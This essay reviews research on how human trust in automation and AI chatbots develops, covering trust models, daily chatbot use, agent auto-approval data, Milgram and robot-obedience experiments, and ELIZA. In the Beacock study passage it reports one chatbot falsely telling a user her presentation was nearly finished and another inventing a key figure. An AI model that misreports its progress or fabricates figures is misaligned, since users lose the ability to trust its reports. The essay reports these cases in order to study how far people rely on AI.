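Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody explained why the equation should treat trust as a simple weighted sum, and that it needs measures of performance and faults specific to that experiment. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) questions the participants' ratings because Lee and Moray told them to assess the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability and by their faith and trust in it. That wording may have encouraged them to rate the plant's performance instead of their trust in it.

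Yang and colleagues studied the asymmetry between gains and losses more closely. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then gave them 40 pairs and asked which picture in each pair they had seen. Each time, participants chose an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

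| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly as much as three right ones raised it. Trust also rose more when the aid saved people from their own mistake than when it agreed with what they already knew. A wrong recommendation did less damage if people had ignored it and got the answer right anyway. So an administrator who checks the chatbot's answer and catches a wrong leave balance before anyone acts on it will probably lose less trust in the chatbot than one who hears about the same error from an angry colleague.

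Despite these quirks, participants ended up trusting the more accurate aids more. After 40 trials, trust averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one at 80% and 82 for the one at 90%. But participants got feedback that chatbot users rarely get. After every trial, the screen showed whether their final answer was correct, and with only two pictures to choose from, they could work out whether the aid had been right.

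Trust doesn't always rise with use. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) tested the effect of telling lay users about an AI model's limitations and found that trust declined over 15 trials. The decline was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for which version of the experiment each person saw, so it is weak evidence of a general trend in either direction.

### An error nobody notices

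A simpler rule than Lee and Moray's makes it easier to see what happens without feedback. The numbers are invented for illustration. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. Each success moves it 10% of the way to 1, and each failure moves it 40% of the way to 0.

The administrator's trust rises from 0.5 to 0.55 after the first good reply and to 0.595 after the second. After ten good replies it is about 0.83. One bad reply then brings it back to about 0.50.

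Suppose instead that she doesn't notice the eleventh reply is wrong. She has no reason to treat it differently from the ten before it, so her trust rises to 0.84, compared with 0.50 when she notices the same mistake.

Over many replies, trust settles at the level where its average rises and falls cancel out. If the user notices errors in a fraction f of replies, that level is (1 − f) / (1 + 3f).

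| Replies that are wrong | Errors she notices | Noticed errors as a share of all replies (f) | Trust settles around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 10% | 0.69 |
| 10% | Half | 5% | 0.83 |
| 10% | One in five | 2% | 0.92 |
| 30% | One in ten | 3% | 0.89 |

Under this rule, she would trust a chatbot that is wrong 30% of the time more than one that is wrong 10% of the time if she rarely noticed the first one's errors and always noticed the second's. Chatbot errors are often easy to miss because a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one.

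The problem gets worse if her trust also determines how much she checks. Suppose the share of replies she checks equals 1 minus her trust, so she checks half of them when her trust is 0.5 and a tenth when it is 0.9. Suppose also that checking a wrong reply always reveals the error, and that she never notices an error otherwise. When her trust is close to 1, each apparently good reply cuts the share she checks by a tenth of its current value, and each noticed error raises it by about 40 percentage points. But the less she checks, the fewer errors she notices, so she eventually stops checking altogether unless more than a quarter of all replies are wrong. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, she would on average be checking fewer than one reply in 20 after 40 replies.

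Real people surely change more slowly than this, and the rule leaves out stakes. Someone who weighed the effort of each check against the loss it might prevent would keep checking replies about parental leave, and keep finding errors in them, however much she trusted the chatbot. Still, the rule shows how a person could reason consistently from everything she has seen and end up badly calibrated, because what she sees depends on what she checks.

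### Five days of advice from a chatbot

Repetition alone may also make people like something more. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people made-up words, unfamiliar characters and photographs of strangers, some many times and others rarely or never. People rated the ones they had seen more often more favourably, which he called the mere exposure effect. If the same thing happens with chatbots, daily users will come to like a system more whether or not its answers are good, and may mistake that liking for evidence of its quality.

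The most careful study so far of daily repetition is the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, in which 992 people discussed personal relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Each day had its own topic, such as what makes a relationship healthy, how people show appreciation, or where to set boundaries. Besides the memory group and a control group whose chatbot had no personal information, the trial had a survey group. Another AI model turned each survey group member's answers to a long questionnaire about personality, hobbies and life events into a written portrait, which the researchers gave to the chatbot every day. Both personalised groups rated their chatbot as much more tailored to them than the control group did (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the survey portrait).

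Participants answered the same rating questions after every session. Four of the measures below rose in all three groups, as did participants' ratings of how deep and intimate their conversations were.

| Rating | Average change per session | Effect size (d) per session |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| Perceived competence | +0.14 | 0.15 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | 0.12 |
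| Advice uptake | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| Appropriateness of replies | no change | 0.00 |

Advice uptake is how ready participants said they were to accept and act on the chatbot's suggestions. The increase from each session to the next was small, but over the four steps from the first session to the fifth, closeness rose by about 0.6 points and advice uptake by about 0.3.

As the days went by, participants rated the chatbot as more competent but its replies as no more appropriate. Mere exposure would produce roughly this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that exposure was the cause. People may have formed a fair opinion of the chatbot's competence from a run of useful advice, and replies that seemed appropriate on the first day had little room to improve. Akbulut and colleagues gave their participants more than an hour of advice, whereas Zajonc's photographs gave people nothing to learn from.

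Personalisation mattered much less than repetition. It made no difference to closeness, to the number of impossible suggestions people accepted in the overreliance task, to how much they regretted sharing information or to how capable they felt in general. In the first session it reduced advice uptake (d = 0.35 in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group). The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the researchers suspect that the drop came from the instructions to personalise, which both groups' chatbots had received. The survey group's readiness to take advice then grew faster than the control group's, but the researchers estimate that this closed only about half the gap in five days.

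Memory may have made conversations more personal without participants noticing. The researchers counted more pieces of personal information over time in every group, but the count rose fastest in the memory group, even though those participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did. The researchers did not correct this comparison for the number of tests, so it needs repeating.

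Participants in the trial also rated how comfortable they were seeking advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert, before the first session and after the last. Comfort with all three kinds of human adviser fell in the control and memory groups, but comfort with friends and experts held steady in the survey group. After adjusting for starting scores, the survey group ended 0.30 points above the control group on comfort with experts, which was statistically significant, and 0.25 points above it on comfort with friends, which narrowly was not. In the control group, comfort with the chatbot ended 0.62 points above comfort with friends, 0.66 above experts and 1.26 above acquaintances.

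Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire is recognisably a machine, so people don't treat it as a substitute for a human adviser, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation resembles a friend. This would explain the drop in comfort in the memory group but not in the control group, whose chatbot forgot everything overnight. Five days of thinking about strained relationships and personal boundaries may instead have made people warier of asking others. A comparison group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have helped settle this, but every participant talked with an AI.

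The trial had no comparison group, which weakens every finding about change over time, since people may give higher ratings simply because they have settled into a study. The researchers checked whether participants' use of other AI systems explained the results, and it did not. The measure of advice uptake records only what people said they would do. Participants took the overreliance task only once, after the fifth session, so the trial cannot show whether they would have accepted fewer impossible suggestions on the first day. The trial is therefore good evidence that people who talk with a chatbot daily come to rate it more highly within a week, but almost no evidence about whether they check it less.

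After five days, participants also became more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots and telling them intimate things. Acceptance of sharing intimate information rose most, by 0.74 points, and acceptance of seeking advice rose least, by 0.17. People who had personalised chatbots finished somewhat less accepting of AI advice than the control group, which again suggests that personalisation has mixed appeal.

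### From approving each step to interrupting

Usage records can track what people do for longer than five days, though without random assignment. The AI developer Anthropic has published such records for Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, in this case running commands and editing files. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Users could turn this off and let the agent run unattended, which Anthropic calls auto-approval. They could also interrupt it at any point.

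Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

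If approving an action counts as checking it, experienced users check less. They have seen the agent succeed hundreds of times and have stopped looking at each step, as participants in the older experiments did with a steady automated routine. Anthropic prefers to interpret this as a different way of supervising, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

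The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's interpretation less than it seems to, because an interruption isn't necessarily a check. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If those shares also hold for experienced users, experienced users interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Users who approve every action can also refuse a bad one without interrupting, but once they switch to auto-approval they have to interrupt to stop it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

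Less approval doesn't necessarily mean less scrutiny, because new users may not have been scrutinising what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that approval can become habitual and that people catch fewer dangerous commands as the prompts mount up. Manual approval has not been the default on most plans since August. If many of the early approvals were reflexive, giving them up reduces scrutiny only slightly.

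Some of the trend may reflect who becomes an experienced user rather than any change in behaviour. To reach 750 sessions in the five months covered by the data, a person had to start about five a day. People who used the agent that heavily probably differed from other users from the outset, and those who disliked handing over control may have left before reaching that many sessions. Also, because Claude Code started with manual approval, users who preferred another setting could only move towards less manual approval.

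Anthropic's figures for its own staff suggest that some loosening of checks was reasonable. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic used its own model to judge which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate was not measured independently. Still, well-calibrated users would intervene less often as a system became more reliable.

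The number of faulty actions that get through at each level of experience would decide between the two interpretations, but Anthropic's data do not include it. The data do show that people who use the agent more are more likely to let it act without approving each step. Programming is also an unusually favourable case, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. If she stops approving each step but still tests the result, she has moved her check to the end of the process. The administrator has no equivalent test for an answer about the leave rules, so when she stops opening the rulebook, she has no other way to check the answer.

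### Using a system without trusting it

Muir's stages and Lee and Moray's equation both make trust respond to performance, so a serious failure should make people withdraw. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) found daily users who did not withdraw after such failures. The nine researchers, four of them at Google, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and observation in homes and offices. They define agency as a person's ability to shape the world around them. Participants said AI helped them finish tasks, think clearly, manage their feelings, deal with other people and, less often, navigate institutions.

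A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her far more over time than this failure had hurt her, and had even helped her leave a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, took investment advice from a chatbot and found out only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He wasn't put off. "It isn't supposed to be reliable," he told the researchers, adding that he had never trusted it.

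Beacock and colleagues conclude that traditional models of trust can't fully explain how people use conversational AI. Their participants weighed what they gained against the consequences of errors, and usually found the gains greater. Part of the older theory still holds. Lee and Moray's operators compared their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves, and someone who knows little about investing may turn to a chatbot he distrusts because he trusts his own judgement even less. Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour also fits Sal's case. But the cases are evidence against the assumption that a person who says he distrusts a system will be on guard, since Sal expected errors and still missed one for a long time.

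The study can't show how common this is. The researchers recruited people who already used AI every day, so the sample left out anyone who had given up after a bad failure. The benefits are also perceived ones, and the researchers warn that feeling more capable may not mean a lasting gain. They noticed that people with unstable lives (little money, little support or unpredictable days) tended to use chatbots with fewer limits and on more sensitive matters, and reported the largest gains. If that pattern is general, the users most willing to forgive errors may be the ones errors would harm most.

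Trust and checking also appear loosely connected in *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 frequent users. About 67% said they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, while only 37% said they generally trust its answers. If trust replaced checking, people who trusted more should have checked less, but the correlation was 0.01, where 0 means the two are unrelated and −1 means checking falls in step with trust. The data are compatible with correlations from −0.15 to +0.17. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12, so people who trust chatbots more may still check slightly less.

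Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, which tends to hide real links, and recruited mainly young people in technical subjects. The answers also describe only what people believe they do. Some pilots in earlier research remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, and chatbot users may be no better at recalling their checks. Pyae surveyed everyone only once, so the results can't show whether anyone used to check more.

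People say they check some things more than others. In Pyae's survey, 68% said they always verify factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users in the German-speaking world, found that people often verify output that matters to them professionally or personally and usually accept answers to everyday questions without checking. Following the cost rule would lead to much the same behavior. A single rating of "trust in the chatbot" averages over these very different habits, which is one reason it might predict checking poorly.

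In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Ratings of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale, while ratings of how safely it handles data fell from 5.9 to 4.9. Participants' trust thus became more differentiated, which resembles what Lee and See called specificity and could not have been shown by a single trust score. The number who said they tackled difficult problems by thinking, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT also rose, from 3 of 21 in the first survey to 9 of 23 in the last.

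These results are weak evidence. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left between surveys while others joined, so a shift of one point could easily come from who happened to answer. The share who thought that using AI for a thesis is cheating went from 67% to 39% and back to 70%, which seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered than a change in attitudes. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests and describe the study as a pilot.

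Each survey included four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. On the harder ones, participants who had used ChatGPT remained confident that its solution was correct, but over the months they became less confident that they could prove it. On the hardest problem, fewer than half the submitted answers were right. The surveys did not test whether participants could find a planted mistake in a solution, so the fall in confidence may mean either that they were losing the ability to check solutions or that they were realizing they had never had it.

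## How physical presence affects trust and compliance

Getting used to a system takes weeks or months, but physical presence, if it matters, could change what a person does in a single meeting. Nearly all the evidence on presence comes from single meetings. Psychologists first studied presence between people, in experiments on obedience, and robotics researchers later ran similar experiments with a machine in place of one of the people. Many of these experiments measure compliance, or doing what a person or machine asks. People can comply without trust, just as they can rely on a system without trusting it.

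### Orders given in the room and from a distance

Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962. Milgram (1963) asked participants, in the role of "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test, raising the voltage each time on a generator marked from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a participant hesitated, an experimenter in the room told them to continue.

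Milgram tried 23 versions of this procedure. For *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) took the results from his original data sheets. Three versions differ mainly in where the experimenter was.

| Experimenter | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In the room throughout | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Left after explaining the task, with recorded instructions to follow | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
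| Left after explaining the task, in touch only by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |

Obedience fell by 40 percentage points when the experimenter could only telephone. The gap between the two versions without him could easily be chance. But his absence changed more than distance. An experimenter in the room can see which switch the teacher presses and speak up at the first pause, and the teacher has to refuse him to his face. Milgram later described people who gave weaker shocks than ordered while telling the experimenter on the telephone that they were raising the voltage. They found lying to him easier than openly refusing, and they could lie only because he wasn't watching.

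Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 participants. In the four where the experimenter was absent, 33% obeyed to the end, compared with 46% in the rest. After adjusting for other differences between the versions, the odds of obeying were about a third as high when he was absent. Distance explained much less of the variation than the experimenter's conduct did. When he stayed in the room but let participants choose the voltage, one in 40 went up to the maximum. They also warn that many participants doubted the set-up and that the experimenter often departed from his script.

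Participants also obeyed less when the learner was closer. When they could hear the learner from behind a wall, 25 of 40 went to 450 volts. When the learner was in the same room, 16 did, and when participants had to hold the learner's hand to the shock plate, 12 did.

Milgram ran the versions of his obedience experiment at different times, so the groups he compared may have differed in other ways. Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists at SWPS University in Poland, avoided this by randomly assigning 160 people to four room arrangements. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports the results. For ethical reasons, the researchers stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. With the experimenter in the room, 69 of 80 participants obeyed every instruction, compared with 59 of 80 when he was elsewhere. With the learner in the room, 57 of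 80 obeyed fully, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was out of sight.

The experimenter's presence raised full obedience by about 12 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one such study in 20. The effect is in the same direction as Milgram's 40 points but much smaller, probably in part because most people will go as far as 150 volts under any arrangement, which leaves little room for a difference. Unlike Milgram's, this study assigned participants to conditions at random, which makes it better evidence that presence caused the difference.

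### Social impact theory

In 1981 the psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a general rule for how strongly other people affect what a person feels, believes or does:

impact = f(S × I × N)

S is the strength of the people exerting the influence, meaning their status, power or importance to the person being influenced. I is their immediacy, meaning how close they are in space or time and how free the path between them and the person is from barriers or filters. N is how many of them there are, and f is some function that rises with the product of S, I and N. Latané expected each additional person to add less than the one before, so impact grows with N raised to a power below 1. If the exponent were 0.5, four people would have twice the impact of one.

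When Milgram's experimenter left the room, his immediacy fell while his strength and number stayed the same. Because these factors multiply, immediacy should matter more for a source with high standing. In an invented example, if a professor has a strength of 8 and a trainee has a strength of 2, and entering the room raises immediacy from 1 to 3 for each, the product rises by 16 for the professor and by 4 for the trainee.

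Latané left the function f open and gave no units, so the rule can't predict how much a given distance reduces influence. Immediacy also combines several things that an experimenter might want to separate, such as being seen and being interrupted. The rule describes people, and it applies to a machine only if the machine has some strength of its own, which is plausible because people treat computers as social beings in some respects.

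If the rule extends to machines, a robot in the room should influence people more than the same robot on a screen, and the difference should grow with the authority people grant the robot. Researchers have usually varied either the robot's presence or its authority, and rarely both.

### The same robot in the room and on a screen

In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (2007), Powers, Kiesler and colleagues had 113 people take part in a health interview with either a robot or an on-screen character modelled on it. The robot was about 135 cm tall and had an animated face. Some participants were in the room with it, while others saw it life-size over live video on a large screen. The character appeared on a computer monitor or on the large screen. Both the robot and the character spoke aloud, and participants typed their answers.

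The interviewer asked about exercise, diet and flossing for 10 to 15 minutes, and included some awkward questions, such as whether the participant had ever said something to hurt someone's feelings. Participants then filled in a questionnaire beside a bowl of snack bars, and the researchers counted how many they ate.

| Measure | On-screen character | Robot on a screen | Robot in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
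| Words about own bad behaviour | 28.6 (monitor), 22.6 (large screen) | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Pieces of advice recalled | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Rating as trustworthy | 3.64 (monitor), 3.89 (large screen) | 4.04 | 4.33 |
| Rating as competent | 4.70 (monitor), 4.69 (large screen) | 5.05 | 5.34 |
| Calories eaten | no difference | no difference | no difference |

The last two columns show the effect of physical presence, since the robot is the same in both. Being in the same room as the robot led people to rate it higher and recall less of its advice, but made almost no difference to how much they disclosed. People were more guarded with the robot than with the character, whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Powers and colleagues interpret this guardedness as a fear of being judged, which people also feel in front of other people.

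Participants thus gave the highest competence ratings to the adviser whose advice they remembered least. The researchers suggest that the robot's presence in the room distracted them. The memory result comes from a single open question about keeping the mind active, and participants recognised the robot's advice equally well in multiple-choice questions, so the loss may be modest. It would still matter for checking, because people can't later compare a machine's advice with other information if they don't remember it.

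Physical presence affected ratings more than it affected health intentions or eating. Participants who met the robot in the room were somewhat more likely to say they would exercise, floss or eat salads in the coming week, but the difference was not significant, and they ate as many calories as everyone else. Kiesler and colleagues (2008), largely the same team, reported on a nearly identical interview and also found that people disclosed less and forgot more with the robot than with the character. In that paper, though, people ate less when the robot was in the room. Because the two papers conflict on eating, the only measure of health behavior, neither establishes an effect.

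An earlier experiment by Yamato and colleagues, which Powers and colleagues cite, also found a difference between liking and influence. It compared a small rabbit robot with a rabbit character on a screen, each of which recommended names for colours. People felt closer to the robot but followed the character's recommendations more. Designers who want a system to be persuasive, and people who worry that it will be, therefore can't assume that a body makes it more persuasive.

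It is also unsettled whether the robot has to be in the same room. Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, found that people responded differently to a real robot than to an animated character, but concluded that they would respond similarly to the robot if it were somewhere else. On that account, the difference comes from knowing that the robot physically exists.

### Odd requests and false exits

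Agreeing to floss is easy, and a person may intend to do it anyway. Compliance is easier to detect when people would normally refuse or question the request. In one experiment, people moved books around with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on a live video feed. They greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both cases. But when it asked them to put a stack of books in the rubbish bin, they were more likely to do it if the robot was physically there. They also gave the physically present robot more personal space. This is the clearest evidence that presence raises compliance with a machine, although people who thought the request odd may have assumed that the researchers had a reason for it.

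The best-known example of people following a robot they had reason to doubt is an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016). A robot led each participant to a conference room. For some it performed badly on the way, and in several cases it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. Once the participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot, now lit in red, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way the participant had come in.

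Robinette and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 participants followed a robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes before. In a further small test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

Robinette and colleagues counted what people did in the evacuation, so their result may be compatible with the earlier finding that a visible error sharply lowers trust. Some people may have trusted the robot less but followed it anyway because they were in a hurry and it was the only thing offering directions. CBS News reports that people were less willing to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency. They also began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the evacuation, though some still obeyed.

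The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of physical presence, because nobody received the same directions from a screen, a loudspeaker or a person. Participants may also have reasoned that researchers wouldn't send them into danger, or that someone in charge of the building had programmed the route. All 13 participants followed the robot, but if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just failed, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about one time in 18. The experiment does show that a recent, visible failure is not enough to make most people ignore a robot in an apparent emergency. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, the summary of a talk by a member of the team, also takes the general view that people tend to rely on such robots when they should not.

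### A robot as the experimenter

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba put a robot in a role like that of Milgram's experimenter, but with a highly tedious job in place of electric shocks. An experimenter urged participants on whenever they tried to stop. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), one experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the other was a 58 cm tall robot with a child-like voice, which the researchers introduced as having advanced artificial intelligence. Both used the same four prompts, from "Please continue" to "The experiment requires that you continue."

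The human kept 86% of his participants working and the robot 46%, according to Vice. The team had expected people to more or less ignore the robot, so the 46% surprised them too. In Latané's terms, the two experimenters were equally immediate, and the human had more strength. But they also differed in height, voice and apparent age, and a tall robot with an adult voice might have done better.

The same laboratory tested which features of a robot affect obedience. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, compared a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the type of body nor how autonomous the robot seemed made a detectable difference. The researchers suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot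 has.

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, tested whether people would give electric shocks when ordered to by a professor (20 people) or a robot (20 people). They used the procedure that stops at 150 volts. Obedience was very high in both groups, with no difference between them. Groups this small can reveal only a large difference. If 18 of 20 people obeyed the professor, for example, the number obeying the robot would have to fall to 11 or 12 for the difference to be statistically significant. Stopping at 150 volts also hides any differences that would appear at higher voltages, as it may have done in Doliński and Grzyb's study of distance.

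In all of these experiments, a university also backed the robot, so participants who obeyed it may have been obeying the researchers who put it there. None of the experiments included the same orders from a screen, so they compare a robot's authority with a person's but do not show how much the robot's body contributed.

A robot with more authority can have less influence. Two researchers at the University of Toronto had 32 people do tasks with help from Pepper, a commercially sold humanoid robot. For half, the robot was the experimenter and no researcher was in the room. For the other half, a human ran the session and presented Pepper as an assistant. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that people were more likely to accept help from the assistant. This fits poorly with the Manitoba team's suggestion, unless obeying an order and accepting advice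 work differently. A person may keep working for a robot in charge because stopping would feel like breaking a rule, but see no reason to think it knows the answer to a problem.

### Why the reviews disagree

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments that compared people's responses to physically present robots with their responses to robots or virtual characters on a screen. Robots in the same space as the user were more persuasive, made a better impression and led to better performance than robots shown on video. People responded in much the same way to a robot on a screen as to a virtual character on a screen. Li concluded that the robot's presence in the room affects people's responses, rather than the fact that it has a physical body.

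Two later meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, found no reliable advantage for physically present robots. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (2025), Esterwood, Guan and colleagues compared robots in the room with simulated, filmed or virtual-reality versions. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* covers 30 studies, with 1,944 participants, on how far people accept the robot, including their trust in it and intention to use it. Both report effects as correlations, where 0 means that the robot's form makes no difference.

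| Outcome | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How human-like the robot seems | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Sense of being with a social being | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |
| Acceptance, including trust | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.16 |

Li looked at persuasion and performance as well as impressions, while Esterwood and colleagues analysed impressions and engagement. A robot could seem no more human-like in person yet still be harder to refuse, so the Esterwood result doesn't contradict the experiment with the books. The acceptance review is more relevant because it covers trust. Its interval rules out a large average effect on acceptance as a whole, since a correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a d of about 0.3.

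Li also considered only the direction of each result, so a tiny study counted as much as a large one. The average study of engagement that Esterwood and colleagues included had 41 participants. With about 20 people in each of two groups, a study is likely to detect an effect only if d is about 0.9 or larger. Small studies that report a difference therefore tend to exaggerate it, and a survey of directions can't correct for that. Esterwood and colleagues found little sign that researchers had left null results unpublished, but with nine to eleven studies per outcome, their test could detect only a strong bias.

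Some researchers suspect that presence has an effect that shows up in behaviour but not in questionnaires. This is possible, but the pooled evidence doesn't support it. The reasoning is that a participant who sees only one version of a robot has nothing to compare it with, so she may give a 4 out of 7 to whichever version she meets. Roesler and colleagues, whose meta-analysis Esterwood and colleagues discuss, found that physical robots had an advantage on objective measures but not on questionnaires. But Esterwood and colleagues found no reliable advantage in engagement on either kind of measure, and the type of measure didn't explain the differences in acceptance. Powers and colleagues found the opposite pattern to Roesler and colleagues, with clear differences in ratings and few in behaviour.

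The averages may also hide real effects. Between 64% and 79% of the variation among the results that Esterwood and colleagues pooled was more than chance would produce, so the studies probably measured effects of different sizes, perhaps in opposite directions. Some of this variation could come from virtual reality, in which a simulated robot seems to share the person's space. For the sense of being with a social being, the average correlation was −0.25 for screens and almost zero for virtual reality. The interval for screens included zero, and the researchers concluded that the type of display probably didn't explain the variation. But Li's comparison was with screens, so pooling screens with virtual reality would shrink any difference of the kind he described.

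Novelty could inflate the effect of presence in any of these studies. Most participants had probably never shared a room with a humanoid robot, but all of them had seen cartoon characters on a screen. Powers and colleagues thought the robot in the room entertained their participants. Entertainment wears off, and a 15-minute experiment can't show how much of the effect would remain. A hospital porter who passes the same delivery robot thirty times a shift may respond to it quite differently, in ways we can't predict from these experiments.

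The evidence suggests that a robot's physical presence makes little difference on average to how much people say they accept or trust it. In some situations it may make people more willing to do something they would otherwise question, but only a few small experiments support this.

### Phones, earbuds and smart glasses

The AI systems most people keep near them have no humanlike body. A phone is in a pocket all day, earbuds speak directly into the ear, and smart glasses can have a camera that records what the wearer sees. These devices are closer to the user than any robot in the experiments above. Little is known about whether that closeness changes trust or compliance, because research on presence has mostly compared robots with pictures of robots.

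The research on robots may not carry over to phones and earbuds. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, pooled 44 results on how a robot's human-like features affect trust. The overall effect was small, but faces and movement, which earbuds lack, had medium to large effects. Xu and colleagues also mention one study in which people rated a phone they had already used as friendlier and more competent, which suggests an effect of familiarity more than of distance. Powers and colleagues showed people an on-screen character either on a monitor about half a metre away or, much larger, on a big screen over a metre away. They found no reliable difference between the two, but only 19 people saw each version.

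When Milgram's experimenter was in the room, he could watch, prompt at the right moment and make refusal awkward. A phone assistant can prompt but usually can't see what its user does next. Glasses with a camera could do both, though the wearer has nobody to refuse face to face. Such glasses might raise compliance even without a body if watching and prompting account for most of the effect of an authority's presence, but they would add little if the effect comes from the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face. Researchers could find out by giving people the same answers, some deliberately wrong, through a laptop, a phone, earbuds or glasses, and counting how many of the wrong answers each group follows.

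Such an experiment would also have to allow for the effort of checking, which can change with the device even if nobody feels social pressure. On a laptop, the administrator can put the chatbot's reply next to the rulebook. If she hears the same reply through an earbud while a colleague waits at her desk, she can't reread it, and she has to break off the conversation to look anything up. She may then accept more wrong answers simply because checking takes more effort.

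## How human-like conversation affects trust

A chatbot can resemble a person through text alone, without a robot's physical presence. People have responded socially to chatbots since the 1960s, but researchers have only recently begun to test whether that response makes people accept more wrong answers, and their results are mixed.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described his program ELIZA in 1966. The program searched each sentence a user typed for keywords from a ranked list. It split the sentence around the highest-ranking keyword it found and put one of the pieces into a ready-made reply, swapping words such as "my" and "your". If the user typed "I am worried about my job", the program might keep the last four words and return "How long have you been worried about your job?" When it found no keyword, it returned a stock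 phrase such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

ELIZA's best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because such a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming strange.

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum described how people responded to his conversational program ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and must have known it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought it could develop into an automated form of therapy. Weizenbaum concluded that brief contact with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He also argued that society should keep computers out of some jobs, such as judging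 and therapy, however capable they became, because those jobs require compassion and wisdom that a machine can't have.

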